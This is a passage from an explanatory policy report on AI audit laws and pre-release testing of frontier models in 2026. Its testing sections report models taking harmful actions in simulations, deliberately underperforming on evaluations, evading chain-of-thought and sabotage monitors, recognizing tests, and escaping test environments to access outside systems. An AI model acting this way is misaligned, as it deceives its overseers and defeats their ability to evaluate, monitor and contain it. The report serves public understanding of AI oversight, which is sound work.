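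The Illinois audits do not start until 2028. For now, the best evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from New York City, which has required them for some hiring software since 2023. When researchers checked 391 employers there, they found audit reports from only 18.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law uses California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

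Audit requirements had repeatedly failed in other states. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. They also removed audit requirements from bills on health care software and companion chatbots. By July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill.

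Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the act. That section largely copies SB 53's duties on safety frameworks, risk assessments and false statements. The audit report must describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have the power to carry it out.

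The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not expressly entitle the auditor to test a model.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions where it can. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the developer may redact the copy it gives them too. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general obtain an unredacted copy.

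None of this amounts to testing a model before release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois audits as covering "catastrophic risk assessments," but the auditor has to establish only whether the developer complied. In the earlier example, the developer's filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and its framework promises only a review by executives. The auditor would look for a record of that review but would not have to measure the filter's failure rate or judge whether 5% is too high. By then, the model might already have been on sale for months.

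The audit could still affect what happens before a release, because a developer that skips a promised test can expect an outsider to read its records. A developer that breaks its own framework or fails to hire an auditor can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the published report may matter more than the fine.

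Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to be deliberately coordinated, with Illinois adding the audit. He expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. A federal law could eventually set that standard, because Illinois can let developers follow federal rules in place of its own if those rules include equivalent audits.

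### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began enforcing on 5 July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Unlike the Illinois audit, this one measures the software's output and must happen before the employer uses it.

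For the main calculation, the auditor works out what share of each group the software selects, then divides it by the highest group's share. If the software selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 24 of 100 women (24%), the women's "impact ratio" is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law, though rejected applicants could use the ratio as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

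A bias audit also leaves most of a tool's possible faults untested. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 on a large sample but would be useless for finding good employees. The required audit doesn't check whether high scorers do well in the job or whether the software reads résumés correctly, so it could miss an error like the one in the Colorado example. It also doesn't cover age or disability, or include security testing, which might reveal that candidates can raise their scores by hiding text in a résumé.

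In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that the law requires employers to publish. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached another way, such as by a person. Each employer decides whether its tool meets that test and does not have to disclose its decision. An employer that publishes nothing may use no automated tool, may use one the law does not cover, or may be violating the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance."

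Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools treat groups fairly evenly, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude the law did not apply to them. Published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

The Office of the New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's 311 telephone line misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls on the subject, so some people may have tried to complain and failed. Others may never have learned that software had scored them.

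The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Some of these may not be actual violations, because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But such a large gap suggests that the city's reviewers were missing problems.

Illinois should find it easier to identify companies that have not complied. Very few companies are large enough to be covered by its law, and from January 2027 they must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. A missing audit report will then be obvious, but a superficial one will be much harder to detect, particularly for officials who see only a redacted copy.

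### Texas's defense for companies that test

Testing a product can create a legal risk for the company. If its red team finds that the product breaks the law, the team's report may become the state's best evidence in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to limit its testing.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) (Texas Legislature, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, reduces that risk. It regulates particular uses of AI rather than the power of the models, and limits enforcement to a few listed harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. When the attorney general seeks a penalty or a court order, a company has a defense if it discovered the violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing" (the act, quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

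The defense could save a company a lot of money. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the company cannot fix, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. A 30-day violation could cost between $60,000 and $1.2 million in daily penalties alone.

But the defense does not require an outside tester, a particular method or a minimum amount of testing. It requires the company to discover the violation but does not mention correcting it. Read literally, it could cover both a company that finds and repairs a fault before launch and one that sells a harmful product for a year before its first serious test. A court might well be reluctant to protect the second company, particularly if it kept selling the product after finding the fault.

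Another TRAIGA defense weakens the incentive to test. A company is not liable if a third party misuses its AI in a way the act prohibits. A developer that never tested how its system could be misused may therefore have the same protection as one that did.

The act's intent requirement also limits the value of the testing defense. TRAIGA prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove that intent. A bank that tests its credit software and finds accidental bias may not have violated TRAIGA, so it has little need of the defense. It could still face a lawsuit under older discrimination laws, where TRAIGA's defense might not help.

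Law firms also describe compliance with NIST's AI risk management framework as a defense. The passage DLA Piper quotes is harder to interpret, because it adds "an internal review process" after mentioning NIST's framework and similar ones. A court could read this as protecting only companies that follow such a framework and discover the violation through their own internal review, in which case adopting the framework would not be enough to avoid liability.

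### Verification bodies in California, Connecticut and Virginia

Three other states are considering how to approve outside experts who assess AI systems. Supporters call these experts independent verification organizations, or IVOs. A state would set or approve the criteria, an IVO would check whether a system met them, and the developer could use the result to reassure customers or defend itself in court.

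California has gone furthest. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The final text gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an independent verification organization (IVO) and how to suspend one that performs badly, but it does not require any company to hire an IVO (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

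An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise for fields as different as health care and cybersecurity. The final law has no commission, and the agency will consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

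The legal reward for hiring an auditor in California is small. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court would probably have considered a good audit anyway. The clause also applies whether or not the company passed, so a plaintiff could try to use a bad result against it. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Auditors must register by 2029.

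Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a pilot program that runs from October 2027 to 31 March 2031 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The IVOs will check whether models follow best practices for preventing injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms. The program replaced a version in another bill from the same session, which would have had the IVOs check compliance with state AI and privacy laws (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

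A developer that passes can use the verification as evidence if a private party sues it for injury or property damage, but only for the risks the IVO examined. It cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. That last condition makes Connecticut's reward better designed than the Texas defense, which has no condition about corrections.

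The schedule is less sensible because Connecticut officials must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then an IVO may have verified few models, and there may be no lawsuits to show whether the evidence matters in court.

Virginia has no program yet. As introduced, House Bill 797 would have let IVOs apply to the state's information technology agency for a license, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The version that became law in April only directs a legislative commission to study whether such a system is feasible, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). The study has a budget of $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

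| Place | Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must hire an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year |
| New York City | Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Employers that use covered hiring tools |
| Texas | TRAIGA | In force since January 2026 | Nobody |
| California | SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | Nobody |
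| Connecticut | Public Act 26-100 | Enacted; pilot starts in October 2027 | Nobody |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Enacted; study only | Nobody |

Voluntary programs tend to attract companies that expect to do well, since a developer that tests carefully will have good results to show a jury. Careless developers would join only for a large reward, which is dangerous if the tests are weak. The same trade-off applies to Washington's draft liability bill, which would shield companies that document their testing.

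### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Illinois and California both ban payments tied to the audit's result, and California also limits its IVOs to reasonable market rates. But an auditor can still lose next year's contract after a critical report. Auditors of frontier models face a greater risk of this than auditors of hiring tools because they have only a few possible clients.

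The Illinois ban on financial interests also leaves difficult cases because the act does not define the term. Kalkar and colleagues write that Anthropic worked with the consulting firm Accenture in 2026 to set up an evaluation practice. If that practice wanted to audit Anthropic, the two companies would need to know whether their partnership counts as a financial interest. The act also does not limit what other services an auditor may sell to developers or require developers to change auditors after a number of years.

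Personal ties are harder to regulate. Evaluators and developers' employees often belong to the same professional circles and hold similar views about which risks matter, according to research that Kalkar and colleagues cite. This could lead evaluators to overlook dangers that the employees also consider unimportant. Evaluation teams could include people from outside these circles, such as doctors for a medical system or disabled people for an accessibility test.

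Pooled funding would deal with the payment problem more directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and its administrator would pay the evaluators. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding, along with a ban on evaluators who have a financial interest in the developer. Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organizations that evaluate AI, suggest using part of the fund to pay a second group of experts to review disputed findings.

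A fund would be only a partial solution if developers could still choose their evaluators. The state could assign evaluators instead, as California legislators proposed in December 2026 and as Washington already does with the independent reviewers of health insurance appeals.

### What the auditor may see

Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted outside evaluators' access to their models and given them very little time. A survey they quote says that an auditor who sees only what the company selects is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them." The right to all reasonably necessary materials in the Illinois act is a clear improvement, but the act provides no quick way to settle disputes over what is necessary.

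Companies have good reasons to be careful, because test records may contain instructions for making a pathogen, and a stolen copy of a model's weights could be more dangerous than a poor audit. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators work in secure facilities under confidentiality agreements. Before testing began, the evaluator would write down what they needed and why. If the company refused, it would have to offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision.

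They also recommend that auditors be allowed to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding. A company may now gain by withholding a document that would reveal a fault. It would gain less if the auditor could publicly report that she could not reach a conclusion and explain what was missing.

Auditors can have even more trouble getting access when the organization they are auditing did not build the system. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on FAST Enterprises, one of the contractors behind MiDAS, to answer requests for data. The agency failed to give state auditors data that was credible, complete and on time. An employer that buys hiring software may be in the same position, so an audit law needs to require both the developer and the deployer to cooperate.

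Lawmakers also have to decide how much of an audit the public sees. Anthropic's proposal would have evaluators publish their own review of the developer's risk report and comment on whether its redactions were appropriate. In Illinois the developer publishes the report. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full findings to an oversight body, so that officials could check whether a company had redacted a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. The public would get a standard statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limitations.

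### What counts as passing, and who can do the work

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards." Accountants have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI safety has no equivalent. The auditor must therefore rely heavily on the developer's framework, even if that framework is vague.

Connecticut's pilot has a related weakness. Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient IVO, because each IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurements and targets. This variety could produce useful experiments, since nobody yet knows which measurements work best. The state's main protections against lenient IVOs are that it must approve each one and can remove any whose methods are ineffective or misleading. It can also do this after a verified model causes the harm the IVO was supposed to prevent.

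Kalkar and colleagues argue that legislators should decide which risks need independent verification and leave evaluators to test for them. They would also limit each finding to a particular version and use of a system. A model that passed as an email assistant would need another assessment if it changed substantially or before an employer used it to screen applicants. This makes verification more informative, but it is also more expensive because developers update their models often.

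Their broader criticism is that most of the new laws and bills focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks. Hospitals, employers and public agencies need evidence about how a system performs in their own work. An Illinois audit would not have revealed the faulty income rule in MiDAS, and having many bioweapons experts would not help a city check its hiring software.

Business groups say there are too few qualified auditors of any kind. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the auditing field "virtually non-existent." They wanted auditors to have professional certification, a duty of confidentiality and legal responsibility for misconduct. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of rules on who could do them and how.

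That is a better argument for delaying audits than for having none. Experts have little reason to train for a profession with no clients, and a legal requirement would create them. Illinois gave the field almost 18 months to prepare and limited the requirement to very large companies, which should keep the number of audits small at first. States could also pay for training, and they could test evaluators on cases with known answers, as forensic laboratories test their staff.

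Illinois's audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for deciding who qualifies as an IVO. Developers may therefore have to choose their first Illinois auditors before any state has published a list of organizations it considers competent.

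## How frontier models were tested before release in 2026

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, so in 2026 frontier developers largely decided for themselves how to test their models and which outsiders could take part. Test results sometimes led them to delay a release or add safeguards. On 2 June the federal government invited developers to give it early access to their models, and on 12 June it issued a directive that led Anthropic to shut off two models already in use.

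Developers publish their test results in system cards, which are technical reports on how they built, evaluated and released a model. The Norwegian research center Simula compared how open and verifiable several of these cards are in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Two cards from September 2026, one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, illustrate what testing involves.

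### Anthropic's tests of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to its system card for version 5, Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and at first only a small number of trusted partners could use it.

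Testers therefore have to find out how the underlying model could help someone who wanted to cause harm, and whether the safeguards prevent Fable's users from getting that help. Testing Fable alone would not show what the underlying model can do, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out.

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers that detect prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and send them to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Puresource News reported that people in a bug bounty program, which rewards testers for finding faults, spent more than 1,000 hours testing the classifiers. They found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of requests.

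That is a serious effort, but small compared with public use. If a million people each used a model for six minutes on its first day, their use would total 100,000 hours. Most would not be trying to break it, and an hour of expert attack reveals far more than an hour of ordinary use.

For version 5.1, Anthropic reported results on three kinds of risk:

- **Chemical and biological weapons.** The model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.
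- **Automated AI research.** Anthropic rated this risk as low because the model remained well below the ability of its human researchers and engineers. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, tested it and reached findings consistent with that rating.
- **The model's own behavior.** Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, to low.

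In the first result, the model crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, so Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and released it. The company had set both thresholds and decided whether the model had crossed them. An outsider who thought the model was closer to replacing an expert could have objected, but had no power to delay the release.

Anthropic also ran simulations to see whether the model would take severely harmful actions. Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behavior, but the percentages are still useful for comparing the two versions.

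### Outside testers who could not test the final product

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 but did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. eWeek could not establish why. Anthropic had earlier paused some external cybersecurity evaluations after an incident in AISI's testing. The company attributed the incident to failures in both security controls and the model's behavior. A person rejected the code involved, and investigators found no real-world harm.

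Tightening security after such an incident is reasonable, since a test of hacking ability can itself cause damage. But the pause meant less outside scrutiny. Under California's SB 53, Anthropic must disclose how much outsiders took part in its risk assessments, but it can choose different evaluators for each model.

In April, AISI could not properly test the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI had changed the model's safeguards to fix a weakness, and said that outside red-teaming had confirmed that this version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The article concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

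OpenAI relied partly on outside red-teamers, but the company reported their results itself. A fix can fail or create a new weakness, so evaluators need time to repeat their tests after the developer responds to the first round. If they examine only an early version, their findings may not apply to the version people use.

Anthropic released version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, only about two months after 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as one model with different safeguards, though organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for access to Mythos. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR tested this version too, and the system card includes METR's report on the model's capabilities.

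### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September after delaying it earlier in the year because of its cyber capabilities. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got access first and paying ChatGPT users followed within days. OpenAI judged that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra handled difficult requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless ones. The test requests came from real use and from people acting as adversaries. Because OpenAI chose challenging requests, the results show which model is safer on such requests but not how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

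Models like Astra write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers monitor this text for signs of deception or sabotage. OpenAI reported in its system card that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there.

OpenAI also pushed Astra to evade monitoring. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Because testers pushed Astra to do these things, the results do not establish that it would try them on its own.

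OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in its chain of thought. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for an older model, because a model with more control over its reasoning would also be better at hiding such messages.

Because of these findings, OpenAI added monitoring for misalignment to the release whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, such as software that lets it run code, even though this takes significant computing power. It already used a similar system to monitor its own staff's use of the model. Monitoring can catch behavior that tests missed, but OpenAI had found that Astra could sometimes evade very similar monitors.

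### The June order on early access

The federal government's own program began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary process:

1. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model."
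2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before a release to selected partners, which may come well before public release. They are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order. The order sets no standard that a model must pass, and it explicitly rules out creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

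The classified tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that is excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking might not be covered, and neither would a biased hiring tool. The tests are closer to the literal meaning of security testing than most of what developers promised in 2023, but much narrower than Washington's clause on high-risk systems.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several ways the program could miss dangerous models. Developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. Collecting sensitive information about many models in federal systems also makes those systems a more attractive target for attackers.

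Some federal testing was already taking place under agreements that let NIST examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require the government to publish its results.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, even those inside the United States. A company that cannot reliably check its users' nationality has little choice but to block everyone.

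The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

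On 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying it was limiting the release at the government's request. It shared the partners' identities with the government. On 8 July, the administration gave a broader launch what Axios called a "green light".

Critics on both the left and the right described this as licensing in all but name. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argued that no single step created a licensing system, but every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic and would hesitate to refuse a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

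A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same report cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models.

According to an analysis in Just Security, the June order could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing because it relies on no statute that would allow it, and the courts would quickly stop any attempt. But the government may not need mandatory licensing, since the directive to Anthropic used export controls and OpenAI agreed to the government's request without a formal order.

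The critics are right about the practical effect, at least for the most capable closed models. OpenAI delayed a planned open launch until the government was satisfied. Developers faced the power of a licensing agency without the published standards and right to appeal that an ordinary licensing system provides. The public could not tell whether a delay was due to a dangerous test result or a political dispute.

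Conner was particularly concerned that officials could abuse their power by secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or by holding back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. He thought the federal action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and he wanted Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

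### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed framework for early access in early August but did not publish it, so what is known comes mainly from news reports. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the framework asks for testing only of closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the government, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Executives said that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns about the model.

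In September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to release the text of the White House AI framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The text was still secret a month later, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for AISI, which depends on developers' cooperation.

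Keeping some tests secret makes sense because a published set of hacking challenges could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass them. Those reasons do not apply to basic rules such as who must submit a model, how long the review takes and what happens if officials find a problem.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

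1. Controls to monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company acts on them.

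The accord is voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord goes further than Illinois law in one respect, because auditors are supposed to find out whether the controls work, not just whether the developer followed its own framework. In the earlier example of a filter that misses 5% of dangerous requests, an auditor under the accord would have a reason to measure that rate. But no state or federal agency can fine a company for ignoring the accord.

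The original text had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model the next day, before the auditor had looked at anything.

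### What 300 successful tests can show

Even an independent auditor with plenty of time can test only a tiny fraction of the ways people will use a model. If a model safely handles 300 requests chosen at random from the kind users are expected to make, its true failure rate could still be above zero.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one test goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 300 independent tests all go well is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

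(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about once in 20 tries. If a model passes all 300, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 1%, a limit they can estimate by dividing three by the number of tests. A 1% failure rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
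|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower or zero. The limits apply only to the kind of request that the testers sampled. If all 300 tests were dangerous requests, and one use in 10,000 involves such a request, then a million uses would include 100 dangerous requests and, at a 1% failure rate, about one failure. That would be an excellent result if the failure were a minor error, but even one failure could be too many if it gave someone expert help with a biological weapon.

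The calculation also assumes that testers recognize every failure. A dangerous answer can look harmless to someone without the right expertise, and if testers miss half the failures, the upper limit doubles to about 2%, or 20,000 failures in a million uses.

Deliberate attackers are a bigger problem for this kind of estimate because they do not choose their requests at random. They look for weaknesses, learn from failed attempts and share what works. Even an attacker who learned nothing and had an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A skilled attacker could do much better, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger.

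Red-teaming searches for the worst cases. It can uncover a weakness that millions of random tests would miss, but it does not produce a failure rate for ordinary use. Developers need both red-teaming and random testing. A system card that reports "no failures found" is hard to interpret unless it also states how many tests the developers ran and how they chose them.

### Models that can recognize a test

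More tests do not help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested, because the statistics are valid only if the tests are a fair sample of its behavior. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in all 3 million tests in the table and still cause harm after release.

OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without being caught, so this concern is not just theoretical. It affects tests of ability most directly, because a model that hides its hacking skills could stay below the threshold for stronger safeguards. More realistic tests and monitoring after release should help, but a developer would still struggle to prove that a model had shown everything it could do.

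### Changes after release

Test results apply to the version tested. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August, about two months after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed its safeguards to block biology requests about 85% less often. The company wanted to stop blocking legitimate work, and it continued to bar riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology.

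Loosening the safeguards after launch may well have been a good decision, because safeguards that block too much hinder doctors and researchers, and the original settings were deliberately cautious. But bug bounty testers had worked on the launch version, so their results no longer fully applied to the product. A rule on testing before release needs to specify which later changes require new tests, or a developer could pass with strict safeguards and loosen them afterward.

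An article in Tech Policy Press points out that further training after the main training run can also change what a model can do while using very little computing power. Laws that define frontier models by computing power may miss such a change. The article recommends combining a computing-power threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities and a way to detect significant changes made after training.

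A system card can describe a test incorrectly. Anthropic later corrected the card for Fable 5, which had described a change to the grading of one benchmark even though the published scores came from runs without that change. The error was minor and Anthropic disclosed it, but readers of the original card could not have noticed it without access to the underlying records.

### Models that anyone can download

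Anthropic could disable Fable 5 for every customer on the day the government intervened. If the model had been open-weight, anyone could have downloaded it, and Anthropic could not have disabled those copies. Monitoring like OpenAI's would not cover them either.

The federal framework reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies. The exemption avoids burdening developers whose products help researchers and small businesses. It is fairly safe as long as open models are much less capable than the best closed ones, but the government would need to measure their capabilities to know when that was no longer true.

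### Harm before any release

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments, according to Mascellino. A law that requires testing before public release would not have prevented these incidents, and a badly contained test could cause a similar one.

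The delay to Astra illustrates a related gap. When a developer postpones a release because a model is too good at hacking, the public is safer, but the developer still has the model and may use it internally. Staff may give it access to code, computers and confidential data that no outside customer would let it use. The delay does not prevent harm from that internal use or theft of the model.

The accord partly addresses this problem because its controls apply during training as well as deployment, and companies are supposed to keep their models from hacking other systems. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI considers voluntary reports from AI companies insufficient. In remarks published by the institute, Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, the power to investigate serious incidents and more information about how developers use models internally.

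## California's December 2026 bills and the limits of state power

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would regulate what developers do with frontier models inside their own companies. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to check a model for severe risks before their own staff use it, and would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest companies. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how fast those companies can use AI to develop more powerful AI.

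Neither bill is law, and no committee has considered them yet. If they pass, California will have to find people who can carry them out and will probably have to defend them in court. Congress could also override much of both bills with a federal law.

### A different meaning of human control

Colorado's right to review puts a person in charge of one decision about one applicant. In SB 27, "human control" means society's control over how quickly AI develops. The state would limit how much of its computing power a company uses for AI research and how soon the company can use a new model in that research, but nobody would review individual outputs.

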